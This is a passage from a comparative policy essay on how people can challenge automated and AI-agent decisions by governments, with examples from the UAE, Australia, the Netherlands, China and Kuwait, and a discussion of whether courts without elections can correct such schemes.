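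But Article 2 of the law as enacted excludes government data and the government authorities that control or process personal data. Someone refused a permit by a ministry's agent therefore could not demand a human reviewer, although a job applicant rejected by a private company's software could. The exclusion of government data probably also covers a company that runs the agent on the ministry's behalf.

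The gap is wider than in South Korea, where the data protection act excludes only the fully automated decisions that the law permits authorities to make. In the UAE, the data protection law doesn't cover the authority at all, so the woman also cannot use that law to see and correct her data, which would be the simplest way to deal with an outdated register. Middle East AI News reports that the UAE has created a federal authority for AI and data, which could help close the gap if it gets power over ministries.

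### Human responsibility and the pressure for speed

The government does not appear to have published a rule entitling people to know that an agent handled their case, receive the agent's reasons or have a person review the result. The official announcements from April to November contain no such rule, and press reports of the November strategy mention none. The strategy's full text or an internal standard may include one, but applicants can rely only on rules they can find. The Cabinet has considered legal protections in health care, where it decided in May to draft a federal law on AI that would cover legal liability and patients' rights.

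Faisal reports that an "Agent Control Tower" will oversee the agents, with continuous audits by AI systems and human reviewers. This oversight could catch an agent that starts behaving oddly, and might even find the outdated register. But the person who was refused has no part in it, so it is not an appeal.

The official position is that people remain responsible. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She was speaking about AI in lawmaking, three months before the prime minister announced the plan. The August workshop had a similar motto, "Human leads, AI enables". Between her speech and the workshop, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described agents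 capable of "making decisions independently".

These statements are compatible if "responsible" means only that a minister answers for what the agents do. But that kind of responsibility does not help the woman in Sharjah, who needs an official who will look at her file and can change the result.

The government's incentives make that harder to provide. The prime minister said in April that ministers, directors general and their organisations would be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt the new system. A wrong refusal issued in seconds improves an organisation's average time and harms no published target unless someone counts it as an error. The plan requires phased introduction with continuous assessment, and the first agents do low-risk work, but the difficult stage begins when agents handle applications from the public in 2027.

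Speed and human review conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that an official takes 20 minutes over each application, and that an agent takes almost no time. If the agent grants the clear cases and an official decides all those that it would refuse, the work for 100 applications is:

- Officials decide everything: 100 × 20 = 2,000 minutes
- Officials decide the 10 likely refusals: 10 × 20 = 200 minutes

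That cuts the time taken by 90 per cent, far more than the strategy requires. The government would still meet its 50 per cent target if the agent sent up to half of all applications to officials. It could therefore keep its timetable and promise that no agent will refuse anyone without a person's decision.

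## What the cases have in common and where they differ

If the UAE promised that no software agent would refuse anyone without a person's decision, applicants would have somebody who could change the result. They would still need to know that the authority had used software, get its reasons and reach someone independent. Other people with the same problem would still depend on officials to correct it. The table answers these five questions for each scheme. The answers describe the typical person affected, because those who won often had help from a lawyer or a charity. "Rules only" marks places with no known court ruling on such a dispute.

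| Scheme | Knew about the software? | Got reasons? | Reached an independent reviewer? | Could the reviewer change the result? | Corrected for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Partly | No | Rarely, about one debt in 2,000 | Yes | Yes, after a court declaration and a class action |
| Aged-care funding, Australia | Yes | The method is public | Ombudsman, who can only recommend | No, reviewers can only rerun the tool | Not yet |
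| Care hours, Arkansas | Not at first | Not until the lawsuit | Yes, a court | It blocked the algorithm but could not restore nurses' judgement | Yes, for a time |
| Universal Credit, Britain | Yes | The rule was public | Yes, the courts | Only by making the minister act | For future months |
| SyRI, Netherlands | No | No | Only associations did | The court ruled against the whole scheme | Yes |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Not about the risk model | For the debt, not for the selection | Yes | Not on the judges' reading until 2019 | Yes, through compensation |
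| Teacher postings, Italy | Yes | No | Yes, a court | Yes | Through principles for later cases |
| Electricity discount, Spain | Partly | Little | Courts were open to them | Untested, because Civio sued for the code | In part, with Civio's help |
| Ration cards, Telangana | No | Rarely | A few did | The court ordered checks but restored no cards | Only for those who applied |
| Voter rolls, West Bengal | Partly | Partly | Yes, judges and then tribunals | Yes | Each voter had to appeal |
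| Camera fines, China | Yes | Usually | Yes, a court | Yes | In Chongqing, better signs but no refunds |
| Red codes, Henan | Not that officials had set them | No | No | No | A party body punished five officials |
| Benefits, Germany (rules only) | If they ask | Usually | Yes, a court | Yes, it can award a benefit that the law fixes | Associations can rarely sue |
| Benefits, South Korea (rules only) | No right under the data law | On request | Yes, a court | It can cancel but not award | Each person must act |
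| Benefits, Saudi Arabia (rules only) | No clear right | If the agency answers the grievance | Yes, the Board of Grievances | It can cancel a refusal | Indirectly at most |
| Residence permits, Kuwait (rules only) | Perhaps, under a 2014 law | Uncertain | No | No | Only if officials choose |
| Permits from AI agents, UAE (rules only) | No published rule | In reply to a grievance | Yes, federal courts | Yes, it can cancel or order | No, only for the claimant |

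These schemes are not a fair sample. Most became known because a journalist, a charity or a persistent claimant exposed them, so the table probably leaves out the schemes that people found hardest to contest. It can suggest patterns but not how common they are.

### Which patterns hold up

Not knowing about the software was the first obstacle mainly for people whom a program had selected or scored. Dutch parents could read their repayment demands without learning that a risk model had picked them. People who received an automated decision could more often guess that a computer was involved, but they did not know the rule it had applied. Telling people about the software is therefore a weak protection, though many authorities don't do even that. Galetta and Pinotti (2023) estimated that in Italy, authorities in most cases do not tell the people affected that a decision was automated.

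In France, a decision based on an algorithm has been void since July 2020 if the authority did not disclose using one. Maximilien Lanna, who wrote the French response in the collection that includes Zußner and Wang, thinks Mrs Ratatouille would win on this ground alone. But claimants have to raise the point, and people who never suspect that an algorithm was used are unlikely to do so.

Courts find it easier to rule on missing authority, notice or reasons than on a faulty model. Robodebt had no legal basis, Arkansas had given too little notice, and the Italian ministry could not explain its program. A judge can decide these questions without understanding the software. Claimants have also won on the substance when the results showed the fault, as at the badly signed junction in Chongqing. De Bellis mentions a New York case in which an algorithm had reassessed property values, but owners whose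 property had lost value did not get lower taxes. A state court found this arbitrary.

The easier grounds tend to lead to weaker victories, because an authority can supply the missing notice or explanation and then reach the same result. Arkansas tried to do so within days. Dutch tax judges can return a case with instructions and a deadline, which gives the authority another chance to correct its reasoning.

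Individual wins rarely corrected a scheme, and what people challenged mattered more than how many of them won. In Robodebt, hundreds of people won at the tribunal, but each win changed only one person's debt. Four women changed Universal Credit for tens of thousands of claimants because they challenged the minister's refusal to amend the rule.

A reviewer who cannot override the program adds little, as the aged-care assessments show. Della Cananea notes that in some systems people can only complain to a body that may ask the authority to reconsider. The Robodebt tribunal had ample power but reviewed very few of the debts, so power alone is not enough.

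### The same disputes in eleven legal systems

The schemes in the table differ in their software, their laws and the people they affected, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The comparative project behind Mrs Ratatouille's case, published in the Italian Journal of Public Law in 2026, avoids part of this problem by keeping the facts the same everywhere. It uses the Common Core method, which comes from a project that Mauro Bussani and Ugo Mattei launched in 1993 to compare private law in Europe. Experts resolve its invented disputes by considering statutes, rulings, scholarship and official practice.

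Ferrari Zumbini explains that the team applied the method to automated decisions by drafting six general questions and seven disputes, which it discussed with the national experts in Rome in April 2024. The group replaced one dispute, added another and adjusted them all until each could, in theory, arise in every system. The experts covered Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and China. They finished their reports at the end of 2024, and the Italian and American reports were updated in October 2025. *Questionnaire*, by Ferrari Zumbini, Conticelli and Parona, lists the general questions, which include whether a national act defines automated decisions and who builds the software.

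In the case of the refused bonus, the experts agreed that courts can review a decision even if an algorithm was used to make it, but they disagreed on what Mrs Ratatouille would get. An Austrian court would establish the facts and decide itself whether to grant the bonus. A German court would award it if she qualified. If she did not, it would uphold the refusal despite the missing reasons, which the authority could still supply during the lawsuit. The British expert, Gordon Anthony, thought the refusal so arbitrary that a court would probably find it unreasonable.

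In the United States she might not get that far. The American experts, Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman, cite the case of a man who blamed a computer error for the loss of his pandemic stimulus payment. A federal court dismissed his claim without considering its merits, because it did not think the lost payment was enough of an injury to let him sue. The experts add that the ruling may reflect special features of tax law.

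The second dispute concerns Ms Tramp, who wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI program weighs factors such as traffic, population density and her personal and professional circumstances, and gives a negative opinion. The local authority refuses the licence, citing that opinion and the public interest, and refuses to show her the program. Because an official formally makes the decision, it would count as hybrid in Ferrari Zumbini's classification.

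As with the bonus, nearly all the experts thought the refusal unlawful for lack of proper reasons, but they disagreed about access to the program's source code. Zußner (2026), in *Case 2*, says that in Austria Ms Tramp would win because the reasons were inadequate, but would have no right to the code unless it was in the case file. Conticelli reports that Estonia would probably have published the code already. American courts, unlike Italian ones, generally protect the company that wrote the program. In China, a court would weigh the company's trade secrets against the public interest and could order disclosure.

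The third dispute, about Caio, the teacher whom a program sent far from home, shows that access to the code may do little to help the person challenging a decision. Della Cananea finds that most of the legal systems would give him some access. But a German court would expect him to prove that the other teacher was less suitable for the post. Even if he did, the court would normally tell the authority to decide again without the algorithm.

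Openness also depends on what the program is for. French law gives people a right to the source code of public algorithms, but De Bellis explains that it makes an exception for preventing and investigating offences, which covers programs that look for tax or benefit fraud. Dutch courts have likewise refused to order the disclosure of fraud models. A restaurant owner in France may therefore be treated more like one in Italy than like a French fraud suspect.

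### What the experts could not show

The method depends on experts predicting how the law would apply to invented claimants, who have information that real ones lack. Mrs Ratatouille knows that she has been refused, and Caio knows that lower-ranked teachers got the posts he wanted, whereas the people SyRI reported did not know that a report existed. If the project had covered Australia in 2016, its expert could truthfully have listed almost every kind of review, and Australia would have looked better protected than most countries.

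In the project's conclusions, Ferrari Zumbini writes that every system gives people a right to review, but they may lack the knowledge or evidence to use it. For example, she knows of no case in which someone in China has obtained information about a public authority's algorithm through the courts.

Because the team chose disputes that could arise everywhere, the answers reveal little about problems that some countries have largely prevented. Estonia's expert thought the refused bonus was rather unlikely there, since public online services must let people resume an interrupted application or start again. That requirement protects more people than a right to sue, but a comparison of lawsuits hardly shows it. The seven disputes also did not test how long a case takes, what it costs or how many people give up. The answers are most useful for comparing legal rules.

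### How much does legal tradition explain?

If legal tradition decided what people could do about an automated decision, the answers from common-law countries would be similar to each other and different from those from civil-law countries. The table groups four answers from the project. The second row is about a wrong tax demand, the third is about a program that looks for benefit fraud, and the fourth is about a football fan whom police software marks as a potential hooligan because of his tattoos.

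| Question | Yes | No, or not normally |
|---|---|---|
| Can the authority add missing reasons during the lawsuit? | Germany, United Kingdom | Italy, Spain |
| Can the court set the correct tax itself? | Austria, France, Germany | Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| Can an association for unemployed people take part in the case? | Spain, United States; Italy and the Netherlands on conditions | China, France, Germany, United Kingdom |
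| Can the fan challenge the police warning by itself? | Germany, Netherlands | Austria in some cases, China |

None of the rows splits the countries into common-law and civil-law groups. On associations, the United Kingdom has the same answer as France and Germany, and the United States has the same answer as Spain. The British answer concerns claims under the Human Rights Act, however, and English courts have long let campaign groups bring ordinary judicial review cases. Germany and Austria differ in the last row, although their administrative law is closely related.

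The real cases also differ within legal traditions. India and the United States both inherited English law, but India's Supreme Court let an activist sue over 1.9 million ration cards, while an American court would not hear a man's claim over his own lost payment. Italian judges treated a program as a rule they could review, whereas Spain's National Court treated one as a mere tool. Kuwait and the UAE both drew on Egyptian and French models, but a foreigner refused a residence permit can sue in the UAE and not in Kuwait. Some of the closest resemblances are between countries from different traditions. Australia's aged-care reviewers and the Dutch judges who upheld the childcare debts both believed the rules left them no choice.

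Legal tradition affects which arguments claimants make and where they can bring them. A claimant in the Gulf can argue that no authorised person took the decision. An English claimant would more naturally argue that a rigid program had "fettered" the authority's discretion, and might be able to go to a tribunal. Della Cananea attributes some of the differences between countries to history and legal culture, but also finds much in common. He explains the common ground partly by general principles that courts in many countries share and partly by EU law. EU rules on data and AI apply in Ireland, a common-law country, as they do in Germany.

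The rules on who may sue explain more, at least about whether anyone corrected the scheme. Civio and the associations that stopped SyRI could sue without identifying a victim, whereas a court in China, Saudi Arabia or the UAE is likely to review one refusal at a time. But the Telangana ration card case shows that broad access to the courts does not guarantee a broad remedy.

Outside help matters because the sums are usually small, and hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to dispute a Chinese camera fine or a Spanish electricity discount. Victoria Legal Aid backed the cases that ended Robodebt, Bismillah Bee relied on a charity, and Civio helped Spanish applicants. No study seems to compare legal-aid spending with the results of such cases across countries, so this explanation rests on examples, though they come from several legal traditions. It is hard to find a claimant who changed a scheme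 without the help of a lawyer or an organisation.

Delay has a similar effect, and slow cases occur everywhere, from Robodebt to Civio's lawsuit. A long case does less harm if a judge steps in early, as judges did in Arkansas and for the Italian teachers. Otherwise, a person living on a benefit may run out of money before winning. In West Bengal, voters whose appeals were pending missed the election.

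The political system is another possible explanation, since all the successful challenges to whole schemes were in countries with competitive elections. Among those countries, who could sue, who helped them and what the judge could order seem to have mattered more than whether the country's law came from England or France.

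## Can contestability work without elections?

Courts in some countries may have been able to stop or correct whole schemes because voters there can remove the government. But these countries also have newspapers that criticise ministers and charities that sue them, so it is hard to tell whether elections were the reason. Nobody can vote out the governments of China, Saudi Arabia or the UAE, and Kuwait has had no sitting parliament since 2024.

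### Why elections might be necessary

Courts depend on governments to carry out their judgments, because a judge cannot pay out 400,000 refunds or rewrite a ministry's program. An elected government that defies a court gives its opponents a campaign issue. Elected politicians also have a selfish reason to keep courts strong. Tom Ginsburg, an American scholar of comparative law, argued in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that politicians who expect to lose power want judges who can restrain their successors. A ruler who expects to stay for life does not need that protection.

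Elections also give opposition parties a motive to investigate. A person wrongly told they owe a debt usually wants only that debt cancelled, but an opposition party may win votes by finding out how many other people were affected and which minister knew. Reporters can publish what the party finds, and if it wins office, it can order an inquiry with powers that no claimant has.

Judges also need protection, because a ruler who dislikes a judgment can replace the judge or decree that courts may no longer hear such cases. A parliament with a real opposition makes this slower and more public. On this view, the government of a state without elections can withdraw the right to challenge an automated decision as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

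### Why rulers without voters want courts

Ginsburg also co-edited, with the political scientist Tamir Moustafa, the best-known statement of the opposite case, *Rule by Law: The Politics of Courts in Authoritarian Regimes* (2008). The book lists several reasons why rulers who don't answer to voters set up working courts. Judges can reassure investors, lend the regime an appearance of legality and take the blame for unpopular policies. They can also discipline officials. A ruler in the capital cannot watch every local office, and the offices have little reason to report their own mistakes, but citizens expose those mistakes when they sue over, for example, an unlawful fine.

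This argument has some historical support. The annulment action, now used in countries including Italy and Saudi Arabia, developed in France partly under an emperor. In 1864, Napoleon III's government let people bring it without a lawyer and at almost no cost.

A driver wrongly fined because of a traffic camera may need only a fair reviewer outside the police who can examine the photograph and cancel the fine. Refunding 200 yuan does not threaten anyone important. An election would not help the driver get the money back, since voters do not choose a government over one driver's fine.

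Ginsburg and Moustafa also describe how rulers constrain such courts by sending sensitive cases to special courts, limiting who may sue, harassing the lawyers and groups who bring cases, and counting on judges to restrain themselves. Egypt created a constitutional court in 1979 partly to reassure investors. The court later ruled against the government on elections and political parties, until the president appointed a loyal chief justice in 2001.

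Both sides therefore agree that courts work in the areas where rulers want them to, but they disagree about how many of the issues that matter to ordinary people fall within those areas. By far the most evidence comes from China.

### Who wins against the state in China

For *The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits*, Zhang and Liu (2025) collected 1.64 million administrative court documents issued between 2014 and 2020. To measure how often plaintiffs won, they used 237,751 first-instance judgments in suits against governments below the provincial level. They counted a case as a win if the judge accepted at least one of the plaintiff's claims.

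| Subject | Wins in 2014 | Wins in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| Routine matters, such as work injuries, business permits and traffic fines | 37.8% | 45.1% |
| Land seizures and police penalties together | 25.5% | 38.4% |
| Police penalties | 13.7% | 19.8% |
| Police detention | 9.6% | 14.9% |

Plaintiffs also sued more. The courts accepted about 140,000 first-instance cases in 2014 and 251,000 in 2020. The largest increase came in 2015, when a reform required courts to register every claim instead of turning away awkward ones. Suits against the police rose sharply that year although the police were not imposing more penalties, so easier filing probably explains the rise better than worse policing does.

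The reforms behind these figures fit the theory that rulers use courts to watch officials. In a 2012 survey of 1,074 administrative judges, 54.4 per cent said they took the local government's feelings into account when deciding cases. The Communist Party then moved control of local courts' money and staff up to the provinces and sent some cases to courts in other districts. It also required the heads of agencies, or their deputies, to appear in court. They attended 6 per cent of trials in 2014 and more than half by the end of 2020. Each case a local government loses also lowers its score in performance assessments, so plaintiffs who win help the central government, in a small way, to supervise local officials.

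A win rate of 42 per cent is high, but it does not measure how often Chinese officials get decisions wrong, because people with weak cases often do not sue. It also overstates a claimant's chance of winning, because it leaves out cases that ended in a procedural ruling, including suits that the court threw out before considering them. If those counted as defeats, the rate would be considerably lower. The rise is more reliable than the level because Zhang and Liu measured it the same way every year.

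Zhang and Liu found that plaintiffs' win rate stayed roughly the same in traffic cases throughout the period but rose in disputes over employment rights and business regulation.

### On what grounds, and about what

When plaintiffs won in 2020, judges cited a breach of procedure in 74.9 per cent of cases, up from 62.3 per cent in 2014. They cited insufficient evidence in 60.6 per cent, down from 67.0 per cent. A judge can cite both in the same case. The other four statutory grounds, which include abuse of power and "evident inappropriateness", appeared in about 24 per cent. Zhang and Liu think judges prefer procedure because the rules are clear and a procedural ruling offends the government less. Judges in democracies often prefer procedural grounds too.

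This pattern helps some people harmed by software more than others. Someone whom a database has confused with another person can argue that the evidence is insufficient, a ground that still appears in most successful challenges, but if a program followed the rules and the result was harsh, the person affected needs the neglected grounds.

Some subjects rarely reach judgment. Zhang and Liu found 72 cases that mentioned freedom of speech among more than a million first-instance cases. Courts gave judgment in 61 of them, and one plaintiff won because the police had broken the rules when issuing a summons. In most of the others, the police had detained people for three to 15 days over things they had said in public or online.

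Cases about assemblies and demonstrations are more revealing because there are enough of them to compare. Plaintiffs won 142 of 1,300, or 10.9 per cent. In 694 of these cases, the police had detained the plaintiff for taking complaints to central government offices and other sensitive sites in Beijing, and only 31 of those plaintiffs won, or 4.5 per cent. Plaintiffs won 111 of the other 606 cases, or 18.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for police penalties in general. Judges were thus about as willing to rule against the police in these other protest cases as in police cases generally, but less willing when the plaintiff had embarrassed the central government.

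Courts also may not review the acts of the Communist Party, which the law does not treat as part of the government. Zhang and Liu report that local governments increasingly issue decisions jointly with Party bodies to avoid lawsuits. This would have seriously hindered the bank depositors in Henan after officials turned their health codes red, since two of those officials worked for Party organisations.

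### Do officials answer when voters cannot remove them?

Most people with a complaint write to an office long before they consider going to court, and two groups of researchers tested how Chinese officials respond. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou (2017) sent 1,225 letters to city governments in 2012 and 2013 through the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online channel for questions and complaints. The letters came from invented citizens, such as an unemployed person who asked how to apply for income support. Officials gave a helpful answer to 43 per cent of the letters.

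That rate compares well with those in similar experiments in democracies. American members of Congress or their staff answered 52 per cent of letters about immigration problems and 38 per cent of letters about their views on immigration. Italian local officials answered 33 per cent of enquiries, and South African councillors 22 per cent. Distelhorst and Hou caution that a Chinese city government has a huge staff and budget, whereas a legislator may have a few assistants. Still, the experiment shows that officials may answer ordinary letters without an electoral reason.

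Their explanation resembles Ginsburg and Moustafa's. The government learns from letters which policies are failing and where people are angry, but people stop writing if nobody answers, so officials have to be useful enough to keep the letters coming. Consistent with this, cities with more industry and services, and cities with more labour protests, gave better service. Richer city governments did not, once the researchers took these differences into account.

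Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, came closer to an actual dispute. They posted a request on the websites of 2,103 county governments from a man who had lost his job, had a sick mother and a son at school, and had applied for income support. His residents' committee had told him that he was not eligible. He asked the county for help. Some counties, chosen at random, received a version with one extra sentence:

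| Extra sentence | Share of counties that replied |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| He and others in the same position would work out what to do together | about 42% |
| He would report the problem to higher officials | about 40% |
| He was a loyal, long-standing Party member | about 36%, a difference that could be chance |

Both threats made officials more likely to reply, so officials respond to pressure from above and from below even without elections. The hint of collective action also made them more likely to reply publicly. But more than half of the counties did not reply even to the most effective threat. An appeal as of right should not depend on a threat, and threatening to act together is risky in a country where the police detain people for unapproved assemblies.

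Neither experiment measured whether anyone corrected a decision. A county that explained the rules politely counted as responsive, although the man would still have had no money. A more recent conference paper, *Responsiveness in Flux*, suggests that the difference between answering people and solving their problems matters. It uses 670,000 posts from Chinese citizens to the government and reports that when mayors are near a possible promotion, officials' replies contain more symbolic gestures but no better solutions.

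*Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan* reports that, in this democracy, elected local chiefs are less likely to reply to citizens than appointed ones, and that their replies are shorter and worse. Local elections there depend largely on personal ties, so chiefs have little reason to write careful letters to strangers. But the appointed officials still serve under elected politicians, so the comparison is useful for deciding whether local chiefs should be elected or appointed, and provides little evidence about whether a country needs elections.

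### Judgments that the public cannot read

Zhang and Liu could do their study because Chinese courts had put most of their judgments online, but courts have since published far fewer. According to a talk by He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023), the official website received 19 to 23 million judgments a year at its peak between 2018 and 2020, but only 8.93 million in 2022. Courts concluded more than 670,000 administrative cases in 2022 and published only 854 of them, roughly one in 800.

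The Administrative Litigation Law still requires courts to publish their judgments, except those containing state secrets, trade secrets or private matters. But in November 2022 the Supreme People's Court told judges to upload judgments issued since January 2021 to a database that only the courts can use. The instruction leaked a year later, and sources confirmed it to the business magazine Caixin.

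Rulers and claimants have different interests in the internal database. If courts exist to inform the authorities about their own officials, the authorities lose little by keeping the judgments to themselves. A driver fined at a badly signed junction, however, cannot find out that a neighbour has already won against the same camera, and a lawyer cannot learn which arguments work. The Supreme People's Court still publicises model cases, such as the one about the Chongqing junction, but He points out that the public worries about the cases that courts do not publish.

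Courts never published all of their judgments. One study found that by 2017 they had published nearly half with meaningful content, and that 38 per cent of the widely reported cases it checked were missing entirely. These gaps affect Zhang and Liu's results, although they checked whether courts had hidden the government's defeats. They compared 252 cities and found that plaintiffs' win rates did not vary with the share of judgments that a city published. This is reassuring about ordinary disputes, but the test would not detect the problem if every city withheld its few most sensitive cases. The tiny number of free-speech judgments may therefore reflect what courts published as well as what they decided.

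States with elections can be secretive too. The Australian tribunal's Robodebt rulings went unpublished, but politicians there could campaign on the issue afterwards. The protest by He in China was unusually frank, and there was no opposition party to take it up.

### Kuwait without its parliament

Kuwait is the closest test of what happens when a country loses its elected body. The emir always chose the government, so voters could not remove it, but they elected a National Assembly that could question ministers and reject laws. On 10 May 2024 the emir suspended the assembly and some articles of the constitution for up to four years, according to the US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*. The authorities then prosecuted several people, including former members of the assembly, for criticising the suspension.

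Judges had been widening their own powers before that. A 1981 decree-law kept nationality cases out of the administrative circuit, but in a case that began in 2014 the Court of Cassation, the country's highest ordinary court, held that people could challenge the withdrawal of their citizenship. Morgan (2017), in *Comment on the Case No. 3253/2014*, calls it one of the most important constitutional decisions ever. The government had argued that the withdrawal was an act of sovereignty. The judges noted that no law defined that term and gave it a narrow meaning, limited to decisions the government takes "as a ruling authority not as an administrative authority" (quoted in Morgan, 2017). In 2021 the court applied the same approach to a man who was Kuwaiti by birth. According to the Arab Times (2021), it held that courts could review the withdrawal of nationality, though decisions to grant it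 remained beyond review.

In April 2026 a decree closed this route. KPMG's *Flash Alert 2026-111* (2026) reports that Article 22 of Decree-Law 52 classes all nationality decisions as acts of sovereignty and puts them beyond judicial review. The Arab Times' *Kuwait amends Article 16 of Nationality Law with new decree* gives the official reasoning for a related amendment, which is that the government makes such decisions as a ruling authority and not as an administrative body. The government thus used the court's own definition to reach the opposite result.

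By then the authorities had withdrawn citizenship on a large scale, citing fraud, dual nationality and irregular naturalisation. In *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, a report by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Stockwood (2026) estimates that about 70,000 people have lost it, or 250,000 to 300,000 including their dependants. People learned they had lost their citizenship from lists of names in a weekly newspaper. Without valid identity documents they can lose access to banks, jobs and health care.

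Al Amir (2025) reports in *Kuwait to restore rights of women stripped of nationality* that the cabinet set up a committee to hear grievances. The Ministry of Justice also issued a circular telling its staff to recognise some women as Kuwaiti again after they had lost the nationality they gained by marriage. The government can therefore reverse its decisions, but the people affected cannot force it to.

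There is no sign that software selected these people. But the 2026 decree lets investigators use DNA and biometric data. A court could uncover a false match, but a person misidentified this way would now have to rely on the committee.

The missing assembly does not explain all of this. The government had also withdrawn citizenship while the assembly was sitting, as the 2014 case shows. Elected assemblies met for most of the four decades after 1981 and never removed the rule that keeps foreigners' residence cases out of court, which is unsurprising, since foreigners could not vote. A sitting assembly might even have approved the new decree, but the suspension clearly meant that the government did not need to ask. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* reports that in 2025 the executive changed laws by decree without parliamentary oversight.

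Judges kept some independence in individual cases. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities* reports that Kuwaiti courts cleared two popular commentators of publishing fake news. But the government has also moved other sensitive matters to a separate court, a pattern Ginsburg and Moustafa describe. In November 2026 it set up a special appeals court for state security and terrorism cases, according to the Arab Times' *Kuwait Establishes Special Appeals Court for State Security and Terrorism Cases* (2026).

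A court can resist such a restriction without an elected parliament behind it, as the UAE's Federal Supreme Court did in the 2024 medical liability case.

### What elections did for the victims of Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries

Elections did not stop elected governments from running two unlawful schemes for years, partly because the people harmed were a small share of voters. People with Robodebt debts were only about 3 per cent of the 16.4 million Australians on the electoral roll in 2019. In May of that year, almost three years after the scheme went fully online, voters returned the government that ran it. The parents whom the Dutch authorities have recognised as victims are roughly one in 300 of the people entitled to vote. Mark Rutte's party came first in the March 2021 election, two months after the cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and he led the next government.

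The people affected were also mostly poor, and many did not know that others had the same problem. Strictness towards benefit claimants was popular after the 2013 Dutch fraud scandal, so electoral pressure helped to cause the harm as well as to expose it. Elections protect majorities well, but people with incorrect debts are usually a small minority.

Elected governments do not always obey either, as the ignored transparency rulings in Spain and the emergency rule in Arkansas show. Both governments probably lost no votes over this, because few voters had heard of either dispute.

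Elections mattered most after the automated decisions had already caused harm. Labor's victory in 2022 led to the royal commission into Robodebt, and without the evidence it gathered there would probably have been no second settlement. In the Netherlands, members of parliament helped to expose the benefits affair. No comparable public inquiry has examined an official program in China or the Gulf. Elections may not explain all of this, since a free press and independent lawyers also did much to hold governments to account. But a parliamentary opposition can demand documents and gains from doing so.

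Competition between parties can also help before a scandal is over, as the Australian dispute over aged-care overrides suggests.

### Errors, unlawful schemes and political misuse

For routine errors, the evidence favours the view that people need a fair reviewer more than a vote. Chinese plaintiffs often win ordinary cases, and officials answer letters without facing voters. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections, yet its Board of Grievances attracts a growing number of claims. Evidence from the Gulf is thinner, because nobody seems to have measured how often claimants there win. Review also works only if the person knows about the decision, has the time to contest it, and faces an agency whose superiors do not mind losing. Elections do not guarantee any of these conditions, as Robodebt showed.

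Unlawful schemes are a harder test of contestability without elections, and the outcome seems to depend on who designed the scheme. A central government that wants to control local officials may welcome court rulings against local practices. In China, plaintiffs won 45.1 per cent of land seizure cases in 2020, although local governments earn much of their income from land. Zhang and Liu's win rates exclude suits against the central government, so they don't show how judges treat schemes that the rulers themselves designed. China's unlawful block on inspection stickers continued even after local police repeatedly lost in court, which is a discouraging sign.

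No known case in China or the Gulf has ended a national automated scheme as litigation ended Robodebt. This is weak evidence, since such a case might never become public, but it is a reason for caution about the UAE. The prime minister himself set the target for AI agents there, so a judge who found a fault common to thousands of refusals would be ruling against him rather than a careless local office. Elected governments defend their own schemes just as stubbornly, but they are eventually replaced by successors who have no reason to protect those schemes.

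The evidence is clearest for political misuse, where officials turn software against people because of what they have said or might do. Free-speech plaintiffs won one of 61 judgments in Chinese courts, and Kuwait barred its courts from reviewing withdrawals of nationality. Independent review of ordinary fines does not prevent this misuse, because rulers can restrict the courts in political cases and leave routine ones alone. A person may therefore have an excellent chance of overturning a parking fine and almost no chance of overturning a travel ban in the same courthouse.

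Elections do not fully protect people even against this. In India, many voters whom officials had struck off the rolls were still waiting for their appeals on polling day. In August 2026 Kuwait barred all naturalised citizens from voting or standing for parliament, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* (2026), so they will be excluded even if the assembly returns. In both countries, the people with the strongest reason to vote the government out over its decisions may be the ones who can no longer vote.
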